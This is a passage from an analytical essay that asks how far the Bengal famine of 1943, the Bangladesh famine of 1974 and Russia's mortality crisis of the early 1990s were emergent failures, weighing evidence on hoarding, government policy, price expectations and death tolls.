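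A small shortage can do great harm if it falls on few people. If everyone had shared a 5 percent shortfall evenly, each person would have eaten 5 percent less. The Famine Inquiry Commission estimated that the famine seriously affected about 6 million people, a tenth of the population. If the whole shortfall had fallen on a tenth of the population who normally ate an average amount, it would have halved their food. So the poor harvest may well have been necessary for the famine, but it does not explain why the loss was so unequal.

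### Whether people were hoarding

Sen argues that a moderate fall in production became a severe fall in the amount of rice on sale. Farmers and traders normally sell heavily after the winter harvest. In early 1943 they held back much more rice than usual, some hoping for a better price and others afraid of running out.

Holding rice was profitable. Its price had doubled during 1942, while traders in the Calcutta bazaar could borrow at about 7 percent a year. A trader who borrowed Rs. 14 in December to buy a maund of rice owed about Rs. 0.25 in interest three months later. If he expected prices to keep doubling every year, he could hope to sell the rice for about Rs. 16.65, a gain of more than ten times the interest. The price actually reached Rs. 21. He had to pay for storage and might lose some rice to damp or rats, but the margin was wide. A farmer holding back his own crop didn't need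 to borrow.

None of this requires a conspiracy, or even much greed. Suppose growers normally sell a third of their rice and eat the rest. If each decides to keep an extra twentieth of his crop in case of trouble, the amount reaching the market falls by 15 percent. The price rises, which seems to confirm that trouble is coming, and others decide to keep more. Sen thinks the sight of hungry people also strengthened this expectation. The process he describes would be an almost purely emergent failure.

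The authorities also blamed hoarders and went looking for them. H. S. Suhrawardy, Bengal's minister for food supplies, promised that his officials would enter every household. On 7 June 1943 local committees and 30,000 temporary workers began to search the province outside Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. They found little rice. Suhrawardy at first suggested people had hidden it in boats and moved it into the jungle, but soon admitted that most places had reported a deficit. On 7 and 8 August, which the government declared public holidays for the purpose, 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and Howrah. They found about a month's food for the city, including stocks owned by the government and large employers.

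A confidential government memorandum put the stocks found in the districts at a little over 300,000 tons. With consumption at 9.3 million tons a year, that would last Bengal about twelve days. The provincial government stressed that hardly any of it was surplus. Only about 100,000 tons were in stores of 400 maunds (roughly 15 tons) or more, the size a large speculator might keep.

Ó Gráda also reports that the police brought 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July 1943, of which 130 concerned flour, 115 sugar and only 43 rice. The police evidently could catch people hoarding other goods. But the number of prosecutions also depends on where the police looked and whom they were willing to charge, so this is weaker evidence than the searches.

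Ó Gráda also argues from prices after the next harvest that there were no enormous hoards left to release. If speculators had been holding huge stocks, they would have had to sell them once a very large crop came in at the end of 1943, and rice should have become extremely cheap. Its price did fall steeply, from Rs. 40 a maund on the black market to about Rs. 16 in Calcutta by mid-January. But after allowing for general inflation, rice cost roughly as much in early 1944 as it had two years before.

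This evidence applies most directly to the second half of 1943. Sen's account concerns the months after the previous harvest, but the first search began in June. By then, families who had kept extra rice in January could have eaten it, and their poorer neighbours had already sold what they owned. Traders also began to sell old rice at Rs. 18 to 25 as soon as growers were confident that the new crop was good, so somebody had been holding it.

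Still, if people had hoarded a very large amount of rice in the winter and not eaten it, it should have reached the market by summer or turned up in the searches. But prices kept rising until August, and the searches found little. Cautious households may have brought the crisis forward and made it worse, but it is hard to believe that speculators alone turned a sufficient supply into a famine.

### What governments did

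Three levels of government shared responsibility for Bengal's food. An elected ministry in Calcutta ran the province under a British governor. The government of India in Delhi, headed by the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, was responsible for India as a whole. The war cabinet in London controlled shipping.

They first contributed by printing money for the war, which caused inflation. Britain had agreed to repay a large part of India's war spending, but only later, and meanwhile it credited India with sterling balances in London. The Reserve Bank of India could count these as assets and print notes worth about two and a half times their value. In three cities of northern India, the working-class cost of living more than doubled between January 1942 and January 1944. The price of rice in Calcutta rose far more, so general inflation accounts for a large part of the increase but not all.

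Tauger doubts that demand increased much in Calcutta, because hundreds of thousands of people fled the city to escape Japanese bombing, apparently more than found work in wartime construction. But those who fled still needed food, and demand also depended on how much money everyone else had to spend. Sen calls the Bengal famine a "boom famine" because many groups could pay more for food while rural labourers could not.

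The provincial government then disrupted the rice market it was trying to control. Late in December 1942 it seized rice from mills and warehouses around Calcutta. It then tried to buy rice at fixed prices, but according to *The Bengal Famine*, officials bought only 23,000 tons, and releasing it had no effect on the market. On 11 March the government suddenly abolished wholesale price control. *Professor Sen's explanations examined* argues that the government's buying at almost any price, on top of a failed crop, is enough to explain the rise in prices without speculators. Sen blames the same confused policy for encouraging private hoarding. Both accounts give the government, as a very large buyer, an important part in what happened.

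Official statements probably moved prices as well. Rice became much more expensive after the minister announced in February that the harvest had fallen far short. Suhrawardy, who took office that spring, insisted that there was enough. He later explained that talk of a shortage would have increased panic and hoarding. His reasoning made some sense, but his assurances gave the other provinces and London a reason not to send food. In August the government reversed itself again and fixed a maximum price of Rs. 30 a maund. Dealers could not buy rice that cheaply, so many sold off their stocks or closed, and the trade moved to the black market.

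Other provinces had plenty of cheaper rice. In early June 1943 a maund cost about Rs. 30 in one Bengal market, Rs. 18 in neighbouring Bihar and Rs. 6 in Sind, in the far west. Traders would normally have closed such gaps by buying rice where it was cheap and selling it in Bengal. But during 1942 the provinces had banned grain exports, with Delhi's consent. Bihar's governor told the viceroy that he believed in Adam Smith but would accept complete control in a crisis like this one. Under a plan made in Delhi, Bengal was to receive 370,000 tons of rice in the year from December 1942. In the first seven months it received 44,000, about a fifth of what was due by then.

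These export bans are the most interesting part of the story for a study of emergent failure because governments were making the separate decisions. Each province wanted to keep its own food cheap, and none aimed to starve Bengal, but together they cut it off. Delhi ordered free trade in eastern India in May, but prices in the neighbouring provinces climbed to their legal limits and free trade ended in July. About 90,000 tons entered Bengal in June and July without lowering prices there. The bans therefore probably protected some poor people in Bihar and Orissa, and opening the borders earlier might have spread the hardship instead of removing it. Only Delhi had the authority to balance one province's needs against another's, and its plan for moving grain between them did not work properly until late summer.

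The military measures of 1942 had a smaller effect on the total supply. Officials took away the larger boats, and they also removed about 40,000 tons of rice from the coastal districts of Midnapur, Khulna and Bakarganj, most of which they later sold elsewhere in Bengal. The province ate that much rice in less than two days, but the removal left those districts short. Taking away the boats did more lasting damage, because Bengal moved much of its rice by river. By the autumn of 1943 the black-market price was far higher in the east than in the west, and Ó Gráda considers this failure to move rice the one clear way markets failed.

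Jungkow and Anderson (2024), in *Reassessing the Bengal Famine of 1943*, argue that earlier research paid too little attention to the results of the food drive, the geographic link between the famine and the removal policy, and the division of India into separate food markets. The geographic evidence is hard to interpret. Officials took rice from Midnapur, which suffered terribly, but the cyclone had struck there too. Ó Gráda does not name Khulna or Bakarganj among the very worst-affected districts.

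The war cabinet had the clearest opportunity to help. In December 1942 the Indian government asked for ships to bring in 600,000 tons of wheat, and in January the British government turned down most of the request. Linlithgow did not yet seem alarmed, and that same month he told Bengal's chief minister to send more rice to Ceylon even if Bengal went short. By mid-July he was urgently demanding imports. On 31 July Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, put the case for imports to the war cabinet, which blamed hoarding and said imports would not solve the problem. It offered 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat. On 24 September it refused to divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

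The transport minister reported that he had too few ships for the military operations already planned. But the commander of British forces in India argued that importing food was at least as important as importing munitions. Ó Gráda concludes that the shortage would have been manageable in peacetime and that the famine was "the product of wartime priorities".

### How much of the famine was emergent

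The famine counts as unintended, though not comfortably. Valerio (2024), in *80 years on bengal famine*, rejects the charge of genocide because it requires a clear intent to kill, and looks instead at the government's negligent and reckless actions. But "unintended" covers two very different situations. In January 1943, few of the people bidding for rice or restricting its movement can have foreseen two million deaths. By September, the war cabinet had received explicit warnings and chose to use its ships for other purposes.

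While prices were rising, farmers kept rice at home, traders bought early, employers stocked their grain shops and provinces closed their borders, all without an overall plan. But the government had created much of the extra money, was a major buyer and controlled prices only intermittently. The famine fails the dispersal test more clearly from the summer of 1943, because a few people in Delhi and London could have brought in enough food to save many lives. Most of the deaths came after they knew the food was needed.

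The deaths cannot be divided among the causes by percentage, because the causes multiplied one another. Removing any of several might have prevented most of the deaths, so shares calculated by removing one cause at a time would add up to far more than 100 percent. Paul adds an older cause. Districts where more smallholders had been forced to sell land in the 1930s tended to suffer more in 1943, which suggests that debt and insecure farming had left them with little protection. The most defensible verdict is that decentralized buying and selling determined who went hungry in nearly every case, but probably would not have killed two million people without the war and the decisions governments made about it. It would therefore be unfair to attribute all two million deaths to market failure.

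Most of this dispute leaves Sen's account of entitlement failure intact. A labourer whose wage lagged far behind the price of rice could not feed his family, whether the price had risen because of crop fungus, panic buying or government purchases. If the crop was worse than Sen thought, his explanation of the price is wrong, but his explanation of who starved still holds. OxPol reports that Madhusree Mukerjee, whose book on the famine emphasizes London's shipping decisions, made a similar point when asked about Sen at an Oxford seminar, calling his argument a true and profound explanation of the famine.

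## Bangladesh 1974: a rice price panic in peacetime

Eastern Bengal, by then the independent country of Bangladesh, had another famine in 1974. Its war of independence from Pakistan had ended in December 1971, leaving it poor and badly damaged but at peace. The main harvest did not fail, but traders expected it to, and the evidence that their expectations raised the price of rice is stronger than any historians have found for 1943. The 1974 famine is therefore a better test than the 1943 one of whether many people's separate decisions can kill on a large scale, although government decisions in Dhaka and Washington also mattered.

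### Floods, lost work and expensive rice

Floods struck between June and September 1974. *US Policies in Bangladesh* (Crow) puts the rice lost that year at 1.36 million tons, about 12 percent of normal output. Total output fell much less, because the rain that drowns rice in low fields is ideal for rice on higher ground. *Famines and Economics* (Ravallion 1996) reports that the winter crop that began to arrive in November was less than 5 percent smaller than the previous one, which had been unusually large. Sen's figures show that rice output had risen in the districts where the famine was worst.

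Landless labourers lost work straight away because the floods washed out crops they would have been paid to harvest. The price of coarse rice, the cheap kind, rose from 92 taka a maund in January to 263 in October. A labourer whose money wage stayed the same could buy only 35 percent as much rice in October as in January.

Ravallion reports that the price then fell almost as sharply as it had risen, in the week or two before the new crop reached the markets. That is what one would expect if people holding stocks of rice had suddenly realized that the shortage was not coming. However, the monthly figures in Akhtar Hossain (1999), *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine*, are hard to reconcile with such a sharp fall. His index, which compares the retail price of coarse rice in three cities with general wholesale prices, rose from 156 in October to 170 in December and peaked at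 188 in January 1975. The fall may have been too brief or too local to appear in the index, but rice evidently stayed expensive for city shoppers, at least compared with other goods.

### How a forecast raises today's price

Bangladesh had no market where people could set a price now for rice to be delivered later, so anyone storing rice had to guess what it would sell for in a few months. Ravallion's explanation of the famine is based on those guesses.

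Suppose that in August rice costs 150 taka a maund, and that interest, storage and spoilage cost a trader 3 percent a month. Waiting until November pays only if the price will then be above 150 × 1.03³, or about 164 taka. The trader reads that floods have ruined the winter crop and now expects 240, so he keeps his rice. Others do the same, less rice is on sale, and the price climbs until nobody gains by waiting any longer:

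P(now) = expected P(later) / (1 + k)

Here k is the cost of holding rice over the whole period, about 9 percent in this example. The August price rises by almost half, to about 220 taka, because of a belief about November, even though the country has as much rice as it had the day before.

If the belief is correct, storing rice is useful. The high price makes people eat less in August and leaves more for a hungry winter, which is why Adam Smith defended grain merchants. If the crop turns out to be normal, the stored rice comes back onto the market when rice is plentiful. The trader takes a loss, and poor families have gone hungry in August for nothing. Ravallion thinks this happened in 1974, and that Bangladesh could have avoided famine with the rice it had if people had spread its use better over the year.

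Traders can forecast prices wrongly even when they use the available information well. To test whether they had used it well, Ravallion collected newspaper reports of flood damage to the standing crops. If traders had weighed these reports properly, each would have raised the current price only as far as it predicted higher prices later, and the reports would not have helped predict the traders' errors. Ravallion found that traders had overreacted to this public news. Damage reports raised the current price regardless of what prices did afterwards, and the forecasting errors were larger when the reported damage was greater.

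Ravallion also had a survey in which rice wholesalers and others who held rice stocks forecast prices. Every trader in the sample tended to overestimate how much the price would change by the next day. The survey was not done during a famine, but it suggests that the errors of 1974 were not exceptional.

One weakness of the newspaper test is that it covers a single season. If traders reasonably believed there was a one-in-three chance of a ruined harvest, they would have bid up the price, and after a normal harvest their forecasts from the whole summer would have looked too high. This makes it hard to distinguish an overreaction from a sensible precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. The survey is evidence of overreaction, but it isn't conclusive. There are also no reliable figures for private stocks, so the hoarding itself is inferred from prices. Naomi Hossain (2026), in *Theorising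 the politics of famine*, calls the direct evidence of its extent anecdotal at best. Still, researchers of the 1943 famine have no comparable test.

Ravallion also examined whether merchants moved rice to where it was scarce. He found that trade between Dhaka, the capital, and its main sources of supply faced significant obstacles during the famine. Transport was unusually expensive, and local carriers could not insure themselves against the greater risks. Official interference with the movement of grain made the trade harder still.

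### Whether the price was a bubble

In Ravallion's account, traders made mistakes. Quddus and Becker (2000) argue in *Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* that a market can become unstable even if everyone in it forecasts as well as possible. In their model of a storable food, expectations of a higher price can themselves raise the price.

We can see how by splitting the price in the equation above into F, the part that supply and demand justify, and B, the extra that buyers pay only because they expect others to pay still more. The equation still holds if people expect B to grow by the holding cost k. If B might vanish at any time, it has to grow faster while it lasts to compensate for the risk. With a holding cost of 3 percent a month and a one-in-five chance of collapse each month, B has to grow by 1.03/0.8 − 1, or about 29 percent, each month it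 survives. Such a bubble would make the price rise faster and faster, then fall suddenly.

Quddus and Becker tested weekly rice prices for a bubble by looking for explosive growth that the measured influences on supply and demand did not share. They concluded that the results "lend some credence" to the idea that a bubble contributed directly to the famine. That wording is suitably cautious, because economists cannot observe everything that gave traders good reason to expect scarcity. A rumour that foreign grain would not arrive, for example, could have raised prices in a way that looks like a bubble. The model also assumes that traders' forecasts are the best possible, which Ravallion's survey contradicts. So the result is stronger evidence that prices rose beyond what supply justified than of why they did.

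The reason matters for prevention because accurate harvest forecasts should calm traders who have misjudged the crop, but may do little to calm traders who are correctly predicting one another. Akhtar Hossain describes the crisis as the second kind, in which each participant behaved sensibly and together they caused a panic. Households also bought more rice than they needed if they could afford it, and better-off families stopped reselling their subsidized rations, which removed another source of supply.

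Akhtar Hossain disagrees with Ravallion about what started the crisis. Rice began to get more expensive relative to other goods in January or February 1974, months before the floods. Hossain traces the crisis to 1972, when the new government's spending and its loans to state industries helped increase the money supply by 71 percent in one year. Prices in Dhaka rose by 52 percent that year, 33 percent the next and 72 percent in 1974. The money supply grew by only 16 to 18 percent in each of the last two years, which he explains by arguing that people had come to expect inflation and were spending their money faster. In *A Monetary Interpretation Of The 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1993), he had called the evidence for this account suggestive rather than conclusive. It explains the early start better than the floods can, but general inflation alone cannot explain why rice rose by half relative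 to wholesale prices between January and October. The two explanations are compatible, because inflation led people to hold goods instead of money and the floods led them to choose rice.

### Wages and survival

As in 1943, the famine killed mainly people who had to buy their food, including farm labourers, village craftsmen and farmers with too little land. Naomi Hossain reports that the agricultural wage fell by 43 percent between 1973 and 1974. This figure is presumably adjusted for prices, since money wages fell only in some of the famine districts.

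Wages in Bangladesh usually caught up partly with the price of rice. Ravallion found that this adjustment broke down during the famine, and that without the breakdown a day's wage would have bought almost twice as much rice in the worst months. One possible reason is that wages had depended on a tacit understanding among villagers not to undercut one another, which became hard to keep up once people were desperate and migrants from flooded areas were offering to work for less. Each labourer who accepted lower pay to feed his family also lowered what others could earn.

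In Matlab, a rural area southeast of Dhaka, medical researchers were already recording deaths carefully when the famine began. Ravallion compared monthly deaths there with the labour-rice exchange rate in the surrounding district. When the exchange rate halved, deaths were about 46 percent higher. Outside the famine months the link was much weaker, and he could barely distinguish it statistically from no link. A fall in wages relative to the price of rice seems to have been most dangerous for people who already had very little.

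This also explains how a panic can kill people without reducing the year's supply of rice. Let s(x) be a person's chance of surviving on an amount of food x. If he spends a fixed income m entirely on food at price p, then x = m/p. Ravallion shows that a price rise costs more lives than an equal fall saves if

−x·s″(x) / s′(x) > 2

For a steadier price to save lives without lowering the average, a little extra food must matter much more to someone who is starving than to someone who is hungry. Suppose, for example, that the risk of death rises with the square of the price. A steady price of 150 gives a risk proportional to 150², or 22,500. A price that is 100 half the time and 200 the other half has the same average, but the average of 100² and 200² is 25,000, so 11 percent more people die. Ravallion estimated how deaths in the 1974 famine responded to prices, and his simulations showed that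 a steadier price would have saved lives even if the average had been no lower.

### How many died

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the prime minister | 27,000 |
| Crow | Several hundred thousand |
| Mohiuddin Alamgir, used by Naomi Hossain | About 1.5 million |

The prime minister's figure counted people who had starved, and he offered it as a sign that the government had done its best. It greatly understates excess deaths because it leaves out people who died of disease after weeks of hunger. At their peak, the government's relief kitchens fed 4.35 million people, 6 percent of the population. The death rate in Matlab began to rise around June 1974 and did not return to its earlier level for two years, so the total also depends heavily on when the count ends.

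Alamgir coordinated a large survey of the famine, and his estimate amounts to about 2 percent of the population. The evidence clearly supports a toll in the hundreds of thousands. A toll of 1.5 million is less certain, because careful counts exist only for places like Matlab.

### Why traders bet against the government

Holding rice for a higher price is risky if the government can suddenly put a large amount on the market. In 1974, people holding rice in Bangladesh had good reason to think the government could not. Public stocks had fallen to about 200,000 tons in March, well below the 500,000 tons that officials treated as the danger level ten years later. World grain prices were high and the government had hardly any foreign currency, so it depended on gifts and cheap loans of food.

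In March 1973 it had asked the United States for 850,000 tons of grain. Crow set out what arrived, in thousands of metric tons.

| Year to June | US food aid | All food aid | All grain imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 515 | 1,443 | 2,558 |
| 1974 | 87 | 641 | 1,696 |
| 1975 | 845 | 1,698 | 2,314 |

Rehman Sobhan, then a member of Bangladesh's Planning Commission, says that on 29 May 1974 the US ambassador made further aid conditional on Bangladesh ending its exports of jute sacks to Cuba. American law barred this kind of aid to countries that traded with Cuba. The sacks were worth about $5 million. The United States made no new aid commitments until the last sacks had left in October, at the height of the famine.

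American officials told Crow that they did not believe there had been an embargo, and that poor crops and large sales to the Soviet Union had left less food to give. But Bangladesh's share of the aid programme also fell, from 8 percent to 3 percent, before rising to 19 percent the next year, so a general shortage cannot fully explain the cut. Akhtar Hossain thinks the cut made little difference, since only about 20,000 tons were held up in September. That may be true of September, but US aid over the whole year was 428,000 tons lower than the year before. Ravallion argues that donors' threats early in 1974 had already convinced people holding rice stocks that the government could not bring prices down.

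The government did not have enough grain for everyone, so it kept up rations for the main towns, the army, the police and state employees, and cut what it sent to the rural poor. Rural rations and relief averaged 150,000 tons a month in 1972–73 but only 59,000 in 1974. Crow estimates that this led people to seek about 90,000 more tons a month on the open market, just as traders were holding rice back. Townspeople were less than 9 percent of the population but received nearly 60 percent of the rations. Naomi Hossain argues that the government favored them because the urban middle class was organized, angry about prices and able to threaten it, while the starving villagers were no danger. Officials opened 5,792 relief kitchens from September, but some gave people who had walked miles only two or three hundred calories of bread a day.

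Events in 1984 help show how much confidence in the government mattered. Floods that year destroyed about as much rice as those of 1974, and again prices were rising and public stocks were low. This time the government had foreign currency, and in less than a week it bought some 455,000 tons of rice from Thailand and Burma. Coarse rice went from 255 taka a maund in January to 287 in October, a rise of 13 percent, compared with 186 percent in 1974, and there was no famine. Other things may also have helped. By 1984 Bangladesh also had public works that paid in food, and traders were smuggling in rice from India, perhaps as much as half a million tons. But the flood damage was too similar in the two years to easily explain such different price rises.

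The famine of 1974 comes closer than that of 1943 to meeting the three tests for a deadly emergent failure. Many thousands of traders, farmers and households made the decisions that raised the price of rice, and none of them wanted anyone to die. The famine partly fails the dispersal test, because one government withheld grain and another gave most of its supply to the towns. The third test, whether the deaths depended on the economic failure, is harder to apply. Floods would have put labourers out of work even if rice prices had been stable, and years of war and disaster had already used up what many families owned. The share of deaths caused by the panic is therefore unknown, but it was probably large, because similar floods before and since did far less damage.

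### How grain markets behaved in other famines

One panic does not show that markets usually fail in a famine. In *Markets and Famines in Pre-Industrial Europe*, Ó Gráda (2005) examined grain prices during four earlier famines: France in 1693–94 and 1709–10, Ireland in the 1840s and Finland in 1867–68. He compared how quickly price gaps between two places closed in famine months and in ordinary months. The gaps generally closed about as fast as usual during the famines, and prices in different places moved together more closely.

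He then looked for signs of hoarding in seasonal price changes. If farmers hold back grain after a harvest, the price should be unusually high in autumn and rise less than usual by the following summer. Instead, rye prices in five Finnish provinces rose by 23 to 44 percent between September and June in 1867–68, compared with 8 to 14 percent in normal years. Records from one large farm near Paris also show that it sold more of its grain early in the 1693–94 season than in normal years.

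This test can detect hoarding soon after a harvest, but not a panic late in the season. In Bangladesh the price nearly tripled in the months before the winter crop came in, so by the same reasoning 1974 would look free of hoarding. The European results are more convincing because the harvests there had failed. Finland's 1867 harvest was about half the normal size, so grain would have been expensive even if traders had misjudged nothing. Markets that worked well still did not prevent about a million deaths in Ireland and some 1.3 million in the first French famine, because merchants send grain where people can pay for it.

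Markets in several twentieth-century famines worked much worse. In Sudan and Ethiopia in the mid-1980s, sudden price rises, price controls and disrupted trade were common, and prices often depended on local conditions instead of following prices elsewhere. Some officials blocked food from leaving better-off regions. Kenya restricted the maize trade during its 1984 drought, and the spread of prices across 18 markets, relative to their average, tripled within ten months. In Botswana, where many shops competed to sell maize, the spread narrowed slightly during a drought in the same decade. Ó Gráda leaves open why European markets held up so much better than those in Africa and South Asia. Bad government policy partly explains the difference in several of these cases, but it doesn't explain why Bangladesh's traders misjudged their country's harvest.

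## Russia 1990–1994: how many died, and of what

Russian men's life expectancy at birth fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, and women's fell by 3.3 years, according to *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005). *Demographic implications of the Russian mortality crisis* (Bennett, 1998) calls Russia's fall in life expectancy in the early 1990s the steepest on record for any country without war, oppression, famine or major disease.

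Life expectancy in a given year is the average age that newborns would reach if they faced that year's death rates throughout their lives. It is a summary of one year's deaths, not a forecast, so it can fall by several years in a short time and then rebound. Most of Russia's fall came after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Male life expectancy fell by less than a year between 1989 and 1991, and then by six years between 1991 and 1994 (Brainerd 2021, *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union*). Registrars recorded nearly every death, unlike the village watchmen of Bengal, so researchers disagree about the baseline and the causes but rarely about the count.

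### Men of working age

In Russia, death rates rose most among people of working age, whereas a severe economic shock usually raises them most among infants and the old. Brainerd and Cutler report that the death rate of men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74 percent between 1989 and 1994, compared with 25 percent for men aged 65 to 74 and 14 percent for men aged 75 to 84. In a later review, Brainerd reports that the rate for men aged 35 to 44 more than doubled. This may be the same figure, because Brainerd and Cutler often work in logarithms, and a rise of 0.74 in the logarithm of a rate is slightly more than a doubling. For women aged 35 to 44, the rise was 80 percent. Infant mortality rose slightly between 1991 and 1993 and then resumed its decline, and older children's death rates barely changed.

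People with little education died at much higher rates. In a household survey covering 1995 to 2001, people aged 30 to 55 with only primary schooling died at a rate of 1.86 percent a year, compared with 0.23 percent for those with higher education.

Brainerd and Cutler also calculated how much each cause of death contributed to the overall increase.

| Cause | Share of men's increase, 1989–1994 (%) | Share of women's increase (%) |
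|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulatory disease | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| External causes | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| – of which alcohol poisoning | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| – of which homicide | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| – of which suicide | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Ill-defined conditions | 10.0 | 21.0 |
| Pneumonia, bronchitis and tuberculosis | 7.8 | 1.9 |

Deaths from external causes (injuries, violence and poisoning) roughly doubled. The rise in heart disease is harder to explain, because doctors usually attribute heart disease to decades of smoking, poor diet and high blood pressure, none of which can have changed enough in five years.

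### Why hunger and hospitals are unlikely causes

Many Russians had become much poorer, but there is little sign that hunger caused the extra deaths. The proportion of Russians who were underweight did not change. In the household survey, families who were in poverty or had sold belongings to buy food were not clearly more likely to have a man die than others with similar incomes and health. In Sen's terms, wages bought much less than before, but few people fell into the starvation set.

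The quality of people's diets may have mattered more than the quantity. Russians ate less fruit and fewer vegetables in the early 1990s, and Brainerd and Cutler estimate that this could account for 28 percent of the rise in deaths from heart and circulatory disease between 1992 and 1994. Brainerd also cites a finding that people born in the region at the start of the transition grew up to be more than a centimetre shorter than those born just before or after. So people did suffer deprivation, even if it did not cause most of the men's deaths.

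The health service was also deteriorating, but hospitals seem to have treated emergencies about as well as before and had more of them to treat. Patients increasingly had to pay for hospital treatment, and many could not afford modern heart drugs. If worse treatment had caused the deaths, a larger share of sick people should have died. A study of strokes in the Siberian city of Novosibirsk from 1987 to 1994 found that this share stayed the same while the number of strokes rose. Deaths in childbirth, which depend heavily on medical care, rose only from 49 per 100,000 births in 1989 to 53 in 1995.

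### The toll under different baselines

Death rates in 1989 are a misleadingly low baseline, because they had fallen sharply after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol in 1985. Before the campaign, male life expectancy had fallen from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984 (Timonin, Danilova and colleagues, 2017, *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*). If it had kept falling at that pace, without any campaign or crisis, it would have been about 60.3 in 1994. Women's life expectancy rose slightly between 1965 and 1984, from 73.0 to 73.8 years.

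The table compares these baselines with life expectancy in 1994, using 57.6 years for men and Brainerd's figure of 71.1 for women.

| Baseline | Men's shortfall in 1994 (years) | Women's shortfall (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 level | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1984 level | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 1965–1984 trend continued | 2.7 | 3.1 |

More than half of the fall in men's life expectancy disappears if one assumes that the earlier decline would have continued, but the same assumption makes little difference for women. A return to the earlier trend could therefore explain much of the fall only for men.

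Most published death tolls use 1989 as the baseline. A paper from the IUSSP, an international association of population researchers, counts 1.3 million excess deaths by 1993 against the 1989 death rate. Cornia (2022), in *Transition, Recession and Mortality Crisis in the Former Soviet Bloc*, estimates roughly 1.6 million for 1989 to 1994, against the number of deaths in 1989. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because 1994 alone should account for more than 700,000 of Cornia's total, leaving fewer than 900,000 for the earlier years, compared with 1.3 million in the IUSSP paper. Bennett used a model of how Russian death rates normally vary with age and estimated 1.36 to 1.57 million premature deaths in 1990–95. Other demographers have suggested about 2 million for those years.

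The toll is lower if measured against the death rate before the anti-alcohol campaign. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, estimate that the campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year, or 24 percent of the earlier rate. That implies about 1.67 million deaths a year before it began. In 1989, 107 of every 10,000 Russians died, or about 1.58 million people in a population of 148 million. Using the pre-campaign figure instead of the 1989 one raises the expected number of deaths by about 90,000 a year. Over five years, that takes 450,000 off Cornia's total and leaves about 1.15 million. This rough calculation ignores changes in the size and age of the population.

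The often-quoted figure of 4 million excess deaths in Russia in 1990–1995 is far above all of these estimates. Bennett's percentages imply that Russia recorded slightly under 10 million deaths in the period he studied, so 4 million would be about 40 percent of them. But even in 1994, the worst year, the death rate was 15.7 per 1,000, compared with 10.4 in 1986, at the height of the campaign. Measured against that unusually low rate, only a third of the deaths in 1994 were excess deaths, and the share must have been smaller in years with lower death rates. A figure of several million would better fit a larger area or a longer period. For example, UNICEF counted 3.26 million excess deaths across Eastern Europe between 1990 and 1999.

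The 1989 level is a reasonable baseline for counting how many more people died than in the late 1980s. The years before 1985 are a better baseline for estimating the harm done by the economic collapse, because the state had already given up the campaign that kept deaths so low in the late 1980s. This earlier baseline suggests a toll of about a million.

### The campaign and its aftermath

The anti-alcohol campaign began on 1 June 1985. The government, which controlled the production and sale of alcohol, limited shop sales to between 2 and 7 p.m., closed breweries and raised the drinking age from 18 to 21 (Brainerd and Malkova 2024, *Alcohol in the Family*). After two price increases, half a litre of vodka cost roughly a day's pay. Recorded sales fell from 10.5 litres of pure alcohol per person in 1984 to 5.2 in 1986. Russians replaced some of this with home-distilled spirit (samogon), so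 total consumption fell less, from an estimated 14.6 litres to 10.8. The campaign officially ended in October 1988, but alcohol stayed scarce and expensive until about 1990.

Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the end of the campaign caused much of the mortality crisis. They collected death rates from Soviet archives for Russia's regions from 1970 to 2000 and asked whether the regions that had drunk most before 1985 followed a different path from the others. Their model can be written as

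D(r,t) = a(r) + b(t) + β(t) × A(r)

Here D(r,t) is the death rate in region r in year t, and A(r) is how much people there drank before the campaign. The term a(r) accounts for lasting differences between regions, such as climate, and b(t) accounts for whatever affected the whole country in a given year. β(t) measures how many additional deaths in year t went with each litre of drinking before the campaign. If β(t) is 0.1, a region that drank 5 litres more per person than another before the campaign has 0.5 more deaths per 1,000 people in year t than the usual difference between them would suggest.

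They found that deaths fell most in the hard-drinking regions during the campaign and rose most in the same regions during the 1990s. Controlling for local output, employment and private manufacturing did not weaken the result. They suggest that some of the later rise was a return to the upward trend in death rates before 1985, and that the rest was catch-up deaths, which the campaign had only postponed.

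Suppose 1,000 heavy drinkers normally die each year in a region, and a five-year anti-alcohol campaign reduces this to 600. The campaign keeps 2,000 people alive, but many of them have damaged hearts and livers and start drinking again when vodka is easy to get again. If half of the 2,000 die over the next four years, that adds 250 deaths a year to the usual 1,000. Annual deaths then more than double, from 600 to 1,250, though they are only a quarter above their normal level.

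Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, reran the analysis on the same data after separating the Far East from the rest of Russia. In the rest of Russia, where about 80 percent of the population lived, the link between the campaign and later deaths disappeared. In the Far East it remained, but there were 50 times more excess deaths in the 1990s than lives saved during the campaign. This is a serious challenge to the original finding, but Azarova and colleagues chose the regions to separate partly by finding those that most influenced that finding, and removing such regions tends to weaken almost any result.

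They also point to Hungary, where the death rate of men aged 35 to 39 was 45 percent higher in 1994 than in 1988. Hungary had no such campaign, so the catch-up argument cannot explain the increase. Their other objection, that deaths also rose among Russian women, who drank far less than men, has become less convincing because Brainerd and Malkova found that the campaign reduced women's death rates by about as large a percentage as men's. In the regions with the most alcohol-related deaths, overall death rates fell by at least 8 percent in 1986. Brainerd and Malkova's study supports the claim that the campaign saved lives, but it ends in 1990, so it doesn't test whether those people died later.

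### Evidence from individual deaths

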